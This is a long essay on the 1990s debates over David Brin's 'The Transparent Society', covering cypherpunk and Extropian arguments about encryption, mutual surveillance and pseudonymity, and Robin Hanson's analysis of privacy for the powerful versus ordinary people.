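Even mutual transparency can harm people, depending on who finds out about them. Brin believed that openness breeds tolerance, and cited gay people, who had won much wider acceptance by coming out than by hiding. McCluskey thought Brin had the order partly wrong, because growing tolerance had first made coming out safer. He asked how many parts of the United States would be safe for a child known to be a clone. Beth Givens, who ran the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, told Stentz that mutual transparency would not restrain people who "think they have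 nothing to hide" and enjoy policing others. A respectable bigot loses little when his neighbours can see how he lives, but the person he persecutes may lose a job or a home.

Christine Peterson, who directed the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology, reviewed Brin's book for *Reason* magazine in *Nowhere to Hide?*. She reported Brin's view that if everyone could see everyone else breaking some law, prosecutions would become impractical and legislators would have to repeal the bad laws. She answered that until the laws are repealed, officials enforce them unevenly. A friend of hers had just learned that owning a decorative walking stick with a small sword inside made him a felon in California. She wanted the laws reformed before everyone could see who was breaking them.

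### The camera above the keyboard

Brin's best-known argument against encryption is that a spy can get around it without breaking the cipher. In chapter one he imagined a camera the size of a wasp that flies into a room, sticks to the ceiling above the desk, inflates a bubble lens and records every keystroke, including passwords. A spy who can then copy the user's secret key from the computer can read everything that other people encrypt for that user, however long the key is.

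May had already conceded that a spy could bribe somebody or break in. Brin added the prediction that cheap, tiny cameras would make such spying much easier. He also listed planted viruses and secret "back doors" in encryption programs as ways around a good cipher.

Brin was less convincing when he suggested that faster computers might break the ciphers themselves. McCluskey replied that lengthening a key creates far more work for a codebreaker than for the user, though quantum computers might be an exception. But McCluskey accepted that spying on people while they encrypt was a real obstacle.

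The keyboard argument proves less than Brin wanted it to, because somebody has to choose a target and get a camera into the right room. Without encryption, a government that taps a cable can search millions of people's messages at almost no extra cost per person. Putting a $100 camera in each of 100 million homes would cost it $10 billion, even before it paid anyone to watch the footage. Encryption can therefore protect a whole population from routine searches even if it can't protect one suspect the police are determined to watch. Software that records keystrokes would narrow the difference in cost, since nobody needs to enter the room to install it.

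The argument also fits badly with Brin's second city, where homes are private. If laws and the fear of exposure can keep cameras out of bedrooms, they can also keep them away from keyboards, and encryption will work. If nothing can keep cameras out, homes in the second city are not private. Brin would probably answer that the rich could afford to sweep their rooms for cameras and most people could not, so encryption would mainly hide the powerful. That is more plausible than the claim that encryption fails for everyone.

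### Exceptions and enforcement

Brin thought some information should stay secret. His clearest examples in *Akademos* were the addresses of shelters for battered women and the records of psychiatric patients. He accepted that some restrictions on data would be necessary but asked that people try them last. In the book's contents list, he says that encryption, anonymity and "certain forms of deep privacy" will have uses even in a transparent society, and that secrecy may sometimes be the only hope for the "little guy".

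Whistle-blowers are a difficult case for Brin. He compared them to T-cells, which hunt for harmful invaders in the body, and wanted henchmen to inform on their masters. But an employee who exposes an employer may need to hide her name, and the harm she would suffer if it came out surely meets Brin's own test. The book suggests that pseudonyms might supply the legitimate benefits of anonymity without its drawbacks. Yet a pseudonym that officials can trace offers little comfort to someone informing on them, and one that nobody can trace is what the cypherpunks wanted.

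Brin offered few mechanisms for enforcing transparency and warned readers that his was "not a book of grand prescriptions". One of his better ideas, which he gave to Stentz, was that the law could let companies collect people's home telephone numbers but require each company to publish the home numbers of its top fifty officers. This would give the executives a personal reason to behave well.

In the book, he also suggested a small tax or tariff on encryption. Christine Peterson called the idea dubious, and McCluskey doubted that anyone could collect the tax cheaply, because people used dozens of mail programs written in several countries.

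Chapter one never explains how citizens would force a reluctant police department to open its control room. Brin relied on a free press, open-records laws, rival elites who expose each other, and a public that expects to be told. Six years later, he made a more specific proposal in *Transparent Privacy* (2004), an interview with the journalist Shane Peterson for *Government Technology* magazine. He called for an inspector general of the United States, an independent official to whom the inspectors inside federal agencies would report. Those inspectors reported to the heads of their agencies, the same people they were supposed to keep honest. This would be a useful reform, but it relies on one more set of professional watchers rather than on the public. In *Privacy and Power* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that open government fosters liberty while ubiquitous surveillance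 fosters control.

Accountability also depends on people agreeing about what the pictures show. Brin knew that computers would soon be able to alter photographs without leaving a trace, and he proposed having more witnesses. He asked whether anyone would still be arguing about the Kennedy assassination if fifty cameras had been filming instead of one. The critic Dale Carrico replied, in Amor Mundi's *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), that he would first want to know whose cameras they were. Most of them might belong to people with an interest in the same conclusion, and a flood of distractions can bury even a genuine recording. Fifty independent cameras would make a forgery much harder to pass off, but they would not settle disputes between people who accept the same film and disagree about what it means.

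### Page 206 and catastrophic weapons

In the book's most famous passage, on page 206, Brin followed a line of thought he attributed to Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI. He asked readers to imagine that the terrorists who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had toppled both towers and killed tens of thousands of people, or that "nuclear or bio-plague terrorists" one day devastated a city. If the FBI then produced evidence, "real (or exaggerated)", that coded messages had stopped it from preventing the attack, Brin expected it to ask for new powers.

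After the attacks of September 2001, some readers treated this as a prophecy. The passage contains no details of the Patriot Act, the law that expanded government surveillance the following month, although Brin has written that it seemed to predict them. The book mentions only the FBI, and the idea that an attorney general would make the request comes from Brin's looser recollection in the 2004 interview. The Patriot Act did not restrict encryption. Brin did correctly foresee the target and, more importantly, the political reaction.

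In the passage, Brin makes a political argument that if people protect freedom only by keeping information from the government, one disaster can persuade a frightened public to give up that protection. He thought they would do better to let the government have the information and firmly control what it does with it. In 2004 he applied the same reasoning to the Patriot Act, saying he was much less worried by officials' new surveillance powers than by the public's loss of power to supervise them.

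Brin did not ask how mutual transparency would prevent a nuclear or biological attack. None of the book's eleven chapters is about weapons of mass destruction. The tenth discusses how openness between nations could affect peace and war. In an interview with Switch, he said the danger came from countries run by narrow elites, who ignore criticism and blunder into wars. Openness might well help there, because rulers who hear criticism can correct their mistakes.

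Christine Peterson's review tied the argument more closely to weapons. She noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had used sarin, a nerve gas, and that chemical and biological weapons were becoming smaller, cheaper and easier to hide. Spy planes could once find a weapons factory, she wrote, but what looked like a new business in a neighbour's garage might now be one. She thought that arms control and personal privacy, once separate subjects, were beginning to merge.

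Brin's proposal is poorly suited to stopping someone who builds a weapon in a garage. It deters people by ensuring that others will see what they did and hold them accountable, but that has little effect on someone who expects to die in the attack. In 2004 Brin said that attempts to anticipate threats would sooner or later fail and that society must then rely on resilience, as Americans had on September 11, 2001. A country can recover from an attack of that size, but resilience helps much less against a plague that kills most of the population. The public cameras in Brin's second city could show a man carrying equipment home but not what he built there, because Brin had left the home private.

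## Brin against the Extropians and cypherpunks, 1996 to 1999

Brin had defended most of these ideas on the Extropians list before his book came out. His opponents there knew the cypherpunks' tools well, and one, Hal Finney, had helped build them.

Finney started the argument on 5 December 1996 by telling the list that Brin, in his new *Wired* article, was "seriously proposing that privacy is evil". He wondered whether Brin had imagined the society of *Earth* in such detail that he was adopting its customs. The two had exchanged letters about privacy two years earlier without either changing his mind. Brin replied to Finney's post four days later, saying he believed the opposite. About ten people argued over the next two weeks, mostly under the subject line "Brin on Privacy".

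### Did Brin want to ban encryption?

Finney had read an early draft of the book but did not have permission to quote it, so he paraphrased. He said that Brin presented a choice between privacy and freedom and warned that efforts to save privacy would cost people their freedom. He also described Brin's "Third Option" for the Clipper chip dispute, in which the government would get no monopoly on eavesdropping, but individuals and companies could not send scrambled messages. The law should forbid any message the average person couldn't read. Finney took this to mean "Encryption must be banned!"

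Brin denied that he had made people choose between privacy and freedom. He wrote that privacy was a benefit of freedom and that free citizens would always be able to demand some, but that freedom could not survive without accountability. He did not deny the passage on encryption, and said he had been provoked to offer a third choice because nearly everyone else was promoting secrecy. He was resigned to "a brief age of fog", after which he expected mature people to ignore anyone who relied on a mask. He complained that he had never heard a cypherpunk admit that mutual transparency was even an option.

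Judging by the published book, Finney was wrong that Brin thought people had to choose between freedom and privacy, but close to right about encryption. Brin ranked freedom above privacy in case people could not have both, which a hostile reader could easily mistake for a claim that they can't. The book also suggests a small tax on encryption, and Finney (1996) had told the list that the draft favoured some legal or financial penalty so that people would encrypt only exceptional messages.

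Some subscribers thought no such law could work. David Musick pointed out that good encryption can pass for an ordinary message. John Clark, the most combative of Brin's critics, asked how a government that could not keep out hundreds of tons of cocaine would keep out bits, which anyone can copy and hide at no cost. Finney disagreed, expecting a penalty to greatly reduce the use of encryption. He objected to it because criminals would go on hiding their messages while ordinary people became easier to watch. Brin used the same reasoning against privacy laws, which he thought would bind only those who obeyed them, but it applies equally to his own penalty.

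### Which choices were still open

Hanson (1996), in *Brin on Privacy*, began by defending Brin. He agreed that a huge loss of privacy was coming, and thought that people who expected encryption to bring a golden age of privacy were overlooking this. He then asked why Brin treated some outcomes as inevitable and others as open to choice. In the *Wired* article, Brin took it as certain that cameras and databases would record ordinary people, but thought the public could still decide whether to put cameras in police stations.

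Brin found the question opaque, so Hanson put it another way. Brin, he said, assumed that "they" would be able to watch "us" whatever anyone did, and that people could choose only whether "we" would watch "them". Hanson agreed that in that case we should of course watch them. But if the powerful can always hide, while ordinary people can still decide whether to let themselves be seen, he argued, privacy is the obvious choice. His criticism was that Brin had left his main assumption undefended, not that Brin was wrong.

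Brin used history to defend mutual transparency. He wrote that the American government knew more about its people than any large country's government ever had, yet Americans were freer than any people before them because they had demanded more openness each time officials asked for more information. He argued that if the powerful really could hide, it would not matter "an iota" whether citizens had PGP encryption, since the police could defeat it with a battering ram.

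Clark replied that the Soviet Union had known far more about its citizens, since the state employed them and sold them whatever they bought. Hanson's more basic objection was that a link between freedom and open government does not show which kinds of surveillance people can still prevent. He also questioned the iota. Authoritarian regimes have differed greatly in how badly they treat people, and one reason may be that crushing people costs money for each target, whether the state uses battering rams or cameras above keyboards.

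Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, thought the two sides were compatible. He wrote that citizens are freer the more they know about officials and the less officials know about them. He wanted legal encryption for citizens and video surveillance of officials 24 hours a day, with the tapes free to all. He thought citizens also needed complete privacy from one another, because a government could hire some of them to spy. He made an exception to government openness for "secret weapons and such". Hanson replied that "and such" would have to cover a lot, since a government that published its position before talks on trade or pollution would negotiate at a disadvantage, though he thought openness might be worth that disadvantage.

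According to Damien Sullivan, a subscriber who later read the manuscript, Brin would have been happy with Yudkowsky's arrangement, in which the masses kept their privacy while they watched the powerful, but did not believe it was possible. This dispute therefore also depended on Hanson's question about what was possible, which Brin had answered mainly with correlations.

### Armour and light sabres

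Brin wrote that the cypherpunks wanted to protect poor people from the mighty with armour plate and masks. He would rather give people light sabres from *Star Wars* and make kings, priests and rich men walk around in their underwear. He also asked for one case in which masks had made people freer, a challenge he repeated to Stentz two months later.

In *brin on privacy*, Clark (1996) mentioned the people who sold false identity papers to Jews under the Nazis. He also asked whether Brin opposed the secret ballot.

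In a longer answer, Finney defined freedom as control over one's own actions and privacy as control over information about oneself, so he expected them to rise together. He argued that through most of history, people had escaped their masters by moving away or by keeping out of sight of soldiers and tax collectors. People still left small towns, where everyone knew their business, for the anonymity of a city, he said. He admitted that these were individual escapes but thought that millions of them added up. He also mentioned letters from Burmese resistance fighters, who said that privacy software had saved many lives. His one example of a whole society was colonial America, where people far from British control grew used to being left alone and rebelled when Britain tried to reassert it.

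Brin wanted examples of free societies and dismissed other examples as irrelevant. He said that Scandinavians were very free even though they could look up a good deal about their neighbours, and that Athens in its golden age had no secret ballot. He also cited the American Revolution in support of his position, describing it as a revolt about accountability. He promised to join the cypherpunks if tyranny came, but challenged Finney to name a resistance movement of that kind that had won without outside help. He added that he could name one himself.

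Neither man's history is very strong. The colonists had distance from London more than secrecy, and they complained about being taxed by a parliament in which they had no vote, which fits Brin's account better. But Athenian juries voted by secret ballot, and the city denied the vote to women and slaves. Brin's Scandinavian example shows that people can stay free while their neighbours know a lot about them, but not that this knowledge made them free. His challenge also excluded the strongest evidence for masks because it counted only whole societies. False papers saved their carriers from the Nazis, although they did not liberate Germany, and openness about the Nazis' victims would not have saved those people.

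Brin made a better argument about what he called the relativity of secrecy. He argued that one person's freedom generally adds to another's, but one person's privacy may prevent another from holding him to account. He listed governments, wealthy oligarchies, criminals, religions and the technical elite as five dangerous centres of power. In his view, his opponents worried only about governments, while their tools would help the other four to conspire. He said nobody had even tried to answer this.

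Clark had tried three days earlier, writing that everything corporations had ever done was "little more than mischief" beside the evils of governments, since companies do not build death camps. That overlooks the private slave traders who shipped millions of Africans across the Atlantic. Mike Lorrey, an inventor and libertarian, later gave a more careful reply. He accepted that both governments and corporations abused secrecy, but pointed out that they already had it, in classified files and trade secrets, and that PGP would give everyone else the same protection. He also wanted a "Super-FOIA", a stronger version of the law that lets Americans request government records, and thought that spying on governments should be a legitimate form of oversight.

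Lorrey's combination of encryption and open records is more balanced than anything else his side proposed in this exchange. It doesn't resolve Brin's worry that the powerful would make better use of encryption than ordinary people, and neither side had the evidence to settle that question.

### How to make the powerful comply

Clark thought the merits of a transparent society did not matter, because politicians would never agree to live in one, whereas crypto anarchy needed nobody's permission. He compared Brin's idea to a plan in which everybody promises to be nice. Brin had called the federal government the only centre of power that cooperated with demands for openness, and Clark replied that it still had warehouses full of secret documents from the First World War. "Warehouses" was probably an exaggeration, but the CIA did not declassify its formulas for invisible ink from that war until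 2011. In a post of 16 December, Clark asked whether a secret policeman would let a citizen hang a camera around his neck, and whether the president would let people watch him work on television whenever they liked.

Lyle Burkhead disliked encryption, which he compared to painting one's windows black, but he agreed with Clark about this. In *Brin on Privacy*, Burkhead (1996) argued that nobody can "make" kings or rich men do anything. One can only join them, or build a culture in which they don't want to be tyrants. He wrote that George Washington could have been king, but lived among people who despised kings and had helped to make them that way.

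Brin gave a similar answer when a more courteous subscriber asked how he would stop powerful people from using encryption. He relied mainly on culture. He argued that if people understood that freedom depends on accountability, they would distrust anyone who kept secrets, especially the powerful. Almost everyone would give up secrecy once it seemed rude and silly and enough people had been shamed by getting caught. He added that powerful people employ underlings, who can leak documents. Brin noticed that this was an argument for letting whistle-blowers stay anonymous, and accepted it, saying that he was a pragmatist. Beyond that, he proposed that Americans keep demanding more accountability every year, as they already did. He admitted that he did not have all the answers.

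Whistle-blowers meet part of Clark's objection, because a president who refuses a camera still has staff who can disclose what he does. Custom has worked less well than whistle-blowing. Brin expected that in a mature society only "silly paranoics" would encrypt their messages, but in 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on strong encryption for its billion users, most of whom had not asked for it. Official openness did not keep growing either. At a discussion of Brin's book ten years after its publication, Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that the attacks of September 2001 had encouraged the government to embrace secrecy (The Register, 2008).

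Clark also argued that a transparent society would be unstable. If every company except his published its plans, he would know all about his competitors while they knew nothing about him. His company would grow, and others would copy its secrecy. Sean Hastings replied that an open firm would lose where most others were secretive, but that once most firms were open, customers might refuse to buy from one that hid its plans. He compared the two kinds of society to a warm and an icy Earth, each of which tends to persist until a large disturbance tips it into the other.

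Clark found two problems with this. Customers cannot punish a secretive firm unless they know that it is secretive, and with good encryption "the fact that I have a secret is a secret". Even if they did know, a boycott would have to extend well beyond the firm's direct customers. Clark doubted that Intel would turn away the best house painter in Silicon Valley for having a secret, that IBM would stop buying Intel's chips if Intel hired him, or that shoppers would avoid a store for selling IBM's computers.

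Hastings had an answer to the second problem, since a boycott can hurt a firm without spreading to its customers' customers, but he had no answer to the first. Cameras in every room would reveal that somebody was hiding something, but Brin did not want cameras in every home.

The December posts mentioned violence mainly in connection with Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whom the FBI had arrested that April after a long mail-bombing campaign. Brin said that Kaczynski would have used PGP if he could, and that others like him certainly would. Clark answered that Kaczynski had also used a bicycle, and Lorrey that he had bought his materials at a hardware store. Like May, they assumed that a hidden killer would work on a small scale, and nobody in the exchange asked what would happen if the materials to start a plague were as easy to buy.

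### The Extropians divide

Sullivan's views changed over the next year. In December 1996 he still doubted that technology had to end privacy. He wrote that somebody could squash a small camera watching the keyboard, or send other tiny machines to hunt it. He was also troubled by small towns, which had almost no privacy and which people often described as hell for anyone who was different.

In November 1997, after reading the manuscript, Sullivan defended Brin in a post under the name The Low Golden Willow. He liked the slogan "Mutual Assured Surveillance", modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. He summed up one of Brin's attitudes as the view that a country would do better with a press corps and no constitution than the other way round. But he still did not share Brin's deep distrust of encryption.

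Finney repeated his worry about dossiers in the same thread and added that they might include records of web browsing. Sullivan replied that this would not be so bad if he knew who was collecting the information and had equivalent dossiers on them and on those in power. He also thought Brin would laugh at the idea that encryption could deprive the state of taxes, because officials could take a person's car and home. That is a good answer to Clark, who had expected a government to collapse if it could not find people's assets. Sullivan's reply about dossiers is weaker, because a job applicant who knows as much about an employer as the employer knows about him is still the one looking for work.

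Lee Daniel Crocker suspected that Brin disliked the cypherpunks more than he disliked encryption, and sympathised with him. Crocker admired the technology but found its promoters "a bit juvenile and paranoid", and less interesting than people who worried less about privacy. He added that encryption can also serve openness, as digital signatures do. Chris Thompson defended the cypherpunks as a fringe that was pulling everyone else in the right direction, and recalled that readers of *Wired* had similarly dismissed the Extropians as daydreamers.

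The most hostile reply to Brin from inside the movement, Reilly Jones's *"Transparent" Monoculture* (1998), appealed to tradition. Jones called mutual transparency a new name for "Holy Watchfulness", the practice by which monks and early Puritan villagers kept an eye on one another. He thought it worked very well in a community with one morality but became a tyranny when people with opposed moralities had to watch each other. In his example, people who wanted to overturn an abortion policy they considered murder would have to plan in private first, but under transparency their opponents would see every early step. He expected Muslim and Hindu societies to resist exposure to the West, and thought it ludicrous that the very rich would let their servants observe them.

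Sullivan answered at length the same day. He wrote that privacy was a modern luxury and that most people in history had lived under scrutiny. People who want to think in peace, he argued, need freedom from distraction more than secrecy. He also argued that transparency would not require the rich to be generous, because everyone would like to keep his own secrets while seeing everyone else's, and openness comes from all of them prying at once. He answered Jones's fear of foreign enemies by citing the physicist Edward Teller's view that openness had been America's strength against the Soviet Union.

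He did not answer Jones's serious point about planning in private. In 1958 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because exposure had already cost members their jobs and brought threats of violence. The NAACP was trying to hold officials to account, as Brin wanted citizens to do, and needed some secrecy to do so.

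Sullivan thought there was a stronger objection than any Jones had made, which was that transparency "will work too well", as it does in villages. Brin had invited this objection with his own comparison. Trageser (1997) reported in *Freedom a noisy pursuit* that Brin, speaking to privacy advocates at the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference in March 1997, compared an open society to a pre-industrial village where criminals could not hide. Finney and Sullivan had both described people who fled from such places. The only reassurance Sullivan found was that small American towns were not equally transparent for everyone to begin with, since their scandals often involved leaders who misbehaved behind closed doors.

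Hastings had predicted that people who could see everything about each other would become more tolerant. But he did not expect them to tolerate privacy itself, and thought an open society would shun secretive people or, at worst, kill them out of fear. Clark remarked that it sounded like a splendid place to live. In 2008, Brin said in The Register's discussion that people should "fight for a civilisation that chills out", and that young people who had posted embarrassing things online would have to build a more forgiving one. He thus acknowledged that his proposal requires tolerance, but treated it as something people must achieve separately.

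### The Foresight Institute's annotated debate

After the book came out in 1998, Brin let Christine Peterson's Foresight Institute put two chapters on the web for anyone to criticise. Greg Burch, a director of the Extropy Institute, announced the discussion to the Extropians on 28 June.

In *Foresight web enhancement*, a talk from 2000, Tanya Jones explained how the software worked. A reader put the address of Foresight's server in front of the address of a web page. The server fetched the page and added small triangles wherever somebody had left a remark. The colour of each triangle showed whether the remark was a comment, question, statement of support or objection. Readers could attach a remark to a single word or paragraph, and nobody could delete a remark. If an author rewrote the passage, the remark moved to the bottom of the page, where readers could still see that somebody had made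 it. Ka-Ping Yee wrote this part of the software, and Peter McCluskey, Brin's reviewer, wrote a companion program for email.

The arrangement suited Brin's theory that criticism is the best cure for error, since an author could not remove or hide an objection. But when half a dozen people commented on the same paragraph, the triangles stretched across the screen and readers struggled to find anything. Tanya Jones also warned that the tool would not help with somebody whose mind no amount of information could change.

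In *The end of privacy?* (1998), Clark told the Extropians that he had not read Brin's book and had "absolutely no intention" of doing so. He remembered Brin wanting everybody to live every second in a fishbowl, with no private places. But Brin had promised people some privacy in his posts of December 1996. Clark's technical objections were better. He argued that cameras everywhere would need more radio bandwidth than was available, that people could block or jam their signals, and that the wavelength of light limits how small a useful camera can be. These objections apply to tiny hidden cameras, but hardly to ordinary ones on lamp posts.

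Clark said Brin had ended their correspondence by calling him a liar and a "paranoid little boy" and telling him to shut up. Bryan Moss suggested that Clark test Brin's theory by publishing the insults. Finney had mellowed, and wrote that August that he could understand the attraction of proposals like Brin's.

### The cypherpunks' thread of March 1999

The cypherpunks began discussing the book in March 1999, after Bill Stewart mentioned that he had met Brin at a conference and finally read it. Tim May replied that he disliked Brin and thought him careless about crediting other people's ideas. Robert Hettinga, who promoted digital cash, said that Brin had stolen the idea of universal surveillance from the writer Charles Platt, and named Platt as the source of this claim. Peter Trei thought the idea came from a magazine story he had read in the 1970s. Within a day the list had found several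 older versions, including one in Gerard O'Neill's 1981 book *2081*, which suggests that the idea had been circulating for too long to have been stolen from any one person.

One forerunner was Damon Knight's story "I See You", in which an inventor secretly distributes a cheap device that can show any place at any time in the past. An anonymous poster explained that the inventor hid by pasting a false address over the real one on each letter, with glue that gave way after a day or two. Anyone who traced a letter back to its mailbag would find that no letter with that address had gone in. The poster recognised an early version of Chaum's mix, which does not protect a sender who can be watched while writing, and thought the inventor's nosy neighbours would have caught him anyway by looking back at what he did in his workshop.

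Jim Gillogly remembered another story, about a man who gets away with a planned murder because the police can replay all his actions but not his thoughts. Anyone watching a laboratory for signs of weapons work would face the same difficulty, because making a medicine and making a poison may involve many of the same steps.

Hettinga did not mind surveillance if the state had no part in it. He expected the owners of shops and streets to watch their own property, because violence and fraud are bad for business, while dealings online stayed private. This arrangement would combine Brin's cameras with May's markets, but the transparency would not be mutual, because shopkeepers who watched their customers would not have to let customers watch them.

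Jim Burnes looked further ahead, to molecular nanotechnology. He imagined tiny machines drifting through a house's ventilation to record the people inside, and thought citizens could use them against the government more effectively than the government could use them against citizens. If Americans knew even one per cent of the corruption in Washington, he wrote, there might be a revolt the next day. He also imagined people downloading the design of an automatic weapon and making it at home, which he thought would help weaken the state, but he did not consider what other designs they might download.

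Trei was less hopeful. Trei argued that a government that can see everything and has a monopoly on force can rule unarmed people as a dictatorship, even if they can see everything too, as long as it does not mind "being *seen* to be a dictatorship".

### What Brin answered and what he did not

Brin successfully answered the charge that he wanted to abolish privacy, since his book would keep homes private. He also had the stronger argument about taxes, because encryption does not hide a house from tax collectors. He softened his position on encryption from a ban in the draft, if Finney reported it correctly, to a small tax in the published book.

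Brin only partly explained how to make officials submit to being watched. Leaks and public pressure do force some disclosure, and Clark was wrong to treat the project as no more practical than universal kindness. But leaks usually come after the fact, and the second city works only if people can watch the control room while the police are using it. Brin also never explained how shame could discourage secrets that nobody can detect, or what would protect an unpopular person whose neighbours had seen everything and disapproved.

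Trei's objection is the most serious, because it applies even if Brin gets everything he asked for. Brin drew his examples of openness from Athens, Scandinavia and the United States, where enough people could vote or fight that rulers had to care what the public saw. Exposure can end a career in such places. But a ruler whom nobody can remove may even welcome the cameras, because people who watch him punish one dissident will be less willing to dissent themselves.

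## Robin Hanson on privacy for the powerful and for everyone else

Robin Hanson was willing to accept cameras in police stations, but he did not think this obliged everyone else to live under surveillance. In his post to the Extropians on 5 November 1997, he summarised Brin's draft as arguing that big business, organised crime and private individuals can all do harm in secret, so anyone who wants officials to work in the open should want the same of everyone. Hanson replied that history gives much stronger reasons to worry about governments.

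Hanson gave no examples, but taxation, conscription and imprisonment are obvious ones. A government can impose all three on people who never agreed to deal with it, and most of them cannot easily leave. Private power has sometimes been as cruel, but Hanson's argument requires only that officials usually be more dangerous than private citizens. If they are, a country can reasonably demand more openness from them.

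Hanson had found a gap in Brin's logic the year before. Brin had told the list that freedom depended on how well people held their leaders accountable, while personal secrecy varied "almost at right angles to freedom". Hanson pointed out that if this was true, more secrecy for ordinary people didn't threaten freedom. To object to it, Brin would have to show that leaders become less accountable as ordinary people gain privacy, but his claim that secrecy and freedom were nearly unrelated implied that they don't.

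Hanson developed the point in *Privacy and Policy*, an undated essay that discusses Brin's book, which he had read in draft by November 1997. He referred Hal Finney to the essay in February 2001, and Finney replied that Hanson's analysis had come long before his own. In 2008 Finney placed it "back in the 1990s", so Hanson probably wrote it between 1997 and 1999. Hanson called the essay a "simple glib qualitative analysis" and said he was no expert. He was similarly cautious about political labels. His home page summed up his politics as "I don't know", and although he had been on the Extropians list since 1991, he declined to sign up to Extropianism or any other "ism".

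### Changing one thing at a time

Ordinary people are on camera in both of Brin's cities, so the comparison cannot show whether they would be better off unwatched. Hanson proposed holding the privacy of the powerful constant and asking how much privacy everyone else, whom he called "peons", should have.

If the powerful can hide, ordinary people know little about officials, and giving ordinary people more privacy narrows the gap by reducing what officials know about them. If the public can already watch the powerful, ordinary people can keep their own privacy and still watch. In both cases, privacy for ordinary people looks much better than it does in Brin's comparison.

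Brin's best reply is that nobody can change privacy for the powerful without changing it for everyone else. The same encryption program works for a shop assistant and a senator, and a law against secrecy that exempts ordinary people needs some way to identify the powerful. Hanson understood this, writing that Brin wanted to expose powerful people in industry, entertainment, academia and the military, and preferred to make nearly all lives transparent to be sure of catching them. But laws do treat the powerful differently, if imperfectly. Many countries make politicians declare gifts and listed companies publish accounts, while requiring nothing similar of private citizens.

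McCluskey suggested another distinction, asking whether accountability requires knowing what people do alone or only what they do in their dealings with others. A bank's customers may need to see its accounts but not the banker's living room. He thought a world where people kept their finances and sex lives secret, but demanded that software be open to inspection, would be at least as stable as anything Brin had in mind.

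Other subscribers doubted that transparency would apply to the powerful. Wei Dai expected privacy to become expensive, so that only the rich could afford private messengers, country houses and offices free of bugs. He also asked why a government that had paid for the cameras would share the pictures. He concluded that arguing for a transparent society would make a surveillance society much more likely but barely raise the chances of a transparent one. Finney made the same point in August 1998, after Perry Metzger refused to support a transparent society until every American could watch the inside of the National Security Agency's headquarters at Fort Meade on television.

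This is a serious problem for Brin. If cameras are installed in the street first and never in the control room, the campaign for mutual transparency will have helped to build the first city.

Brin had at least one proposal that fell between the two positions. Damien Sullivan, who had read the manuscript, recalled a standard system of pseudonyms that would reveal the owner's identity after "20 years, or something". People could speak privately at first but would eventually have to answer for what they said. The delay might not deter a sixty-year-old minister, who would be eighty when exposed, and it might not protect a dissident who was still living under the same regime.

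### Thresholding

Hanson took his forecast from the computer scientist Mark Miller, who used the term "thresholding" for technology's expected effect on privacy. As Hanson understood the idea, tools for hiding and tools for spying would both improve, so people would have much more privacy in some parts of life and much less in others. Hanson had told the list in December 1996 that little could be done to stop encryption or webcams from spreading.

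Hanson expected people to lose privacy in the physical world. Cameras on buildings, lamp posts, cars and people would record where everybody went and with whom. Companies would combine these records and publish profiles of each person's home, likely income, possessions, friends, lovers and any tendency to get into loud arguments. Owners of private spaces could forbid recording, but he doubted they could enforce the rule once people relied on electronic aids. He thought transcripts of most casual gatherings of four or more people might be cheaply available.

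The word "cheaply" rests on an argument from game theory. Hanson's "Shared Secrets Come Cheap", a 1995 draft listed in *Robin Hanson's Work In Progress with Abstracts*, describes a way to buy a secret that several people can prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that four dinner guests each have a recording and would each lose $1,000 if it got out. A buyer offers $1 to the first guest who sells anonymously, and promises to keep raising the offer, up to $5,000, until someone sells. Every guest can see that somebody will sell before the offer gets that high, and that the other three will then lose $1,000 each and be paid nothing. Each therefore wants to sell just before the others do, and because they all reason this way, the sale happens at the beginning, when the price is close to zero.

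The buyer must have the money and convince the guests that they will be paid, and loyal friends may hold out longer than the players in a model. But the scheme needs only one disloyal guest, and a larger party is more likely to include one.

Hanson expected that people would be able to have more privacy online than before if they took certain precautions. Two people in secure rooms could talk through strong encryption and pay each other in untraceable cash. Their main worries would be that one of the rooms had a hidden microphone or that the other person would gossip. Wei Dai also predicted that people would be watched offline and anonymous online, and he thought most activities would eventually move online. Hanson doubted this because he thought most people would find anonymity too much trouble.

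### The virtual-reality doctor

People who keep long-lived nyms need more than encryption. They can send their messages through mixes, though Hanson was unsure whether governments would allow enough good ones to operate. Even with perfect mixes, anything a nym has in common with its owner can identify the owner.

Hanson's example was a doctor who treats patients in virtual reality under a pseudonym and pays no tax on the income. Week after week, the patients see the doctor's face and walk, and hear the doctor's vocabulary, jokes and anecdotes. Cameras and microphones outside have recorded all of these under the doctor's legal name. Software might disguise the face and voice, but the doctor would still have to avoid telling a favourite story in both lives, every day, for years.

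The doctor's timetable is even harder to disguise. The nym's owner can't be out shopping while the nym is treating a patient, so anyone street cameras record then can be ruled out. Hanson gave no figures, but suppose a million people live in the area and a random half of them are in public view at any hour. One hour of appointments leaves 500,000 suspects, two hours leave 250,000, and twenty hours leave about one. Real people keep similar schedules, so the search would take longer, but a full-time doctor works well over a thousand hours a year. Sick days and holidays supply more clues. Delaying messages would blur the timing, but a patient in a live consultation can't wait for a mix to collect a batch of them.

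The doctor could never meet colleagues in person either. A neighbour who spends freely and stays in a secure room all day might attract tax inspectors even without the cameras.

In Hanson's example, a software engineer could better avoid being identified by taking a well-defined job for a month, working on it part-time, communicating through standard forms with long delays, and then abandoning the pseudonym. An observer would have little evidence linking the pseudonym to the engineer, who would lose little if someone did make the link. Tim May's consultants could work this way, but people whose work depends on long and close relationships could not.

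The case of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, fits Hanson's analysis. Without breaking any encryption, an investigator found that someone using the name "altoid" had promoted the site on a web forum in its early days and had later posted an email address containing Ulbricht's full name. Such searches are getting easier. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that widespread access to AI will let people record much more information and interpret it in much more sophisticated ways. Comparing a pseudonymous writer's prose with that of millions of named writers no longer requires large numbers of human readers.

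### Why most people would not bother

Hanson also argued that a successful disguise requires people to give up too much. Someone who buys a book under a pseudonym cannot safely discuss it with friends. Someone who reviews it under a pseudonym gets no credit for a good review, and can't relate the book to their own life or mention too many other books they have read.

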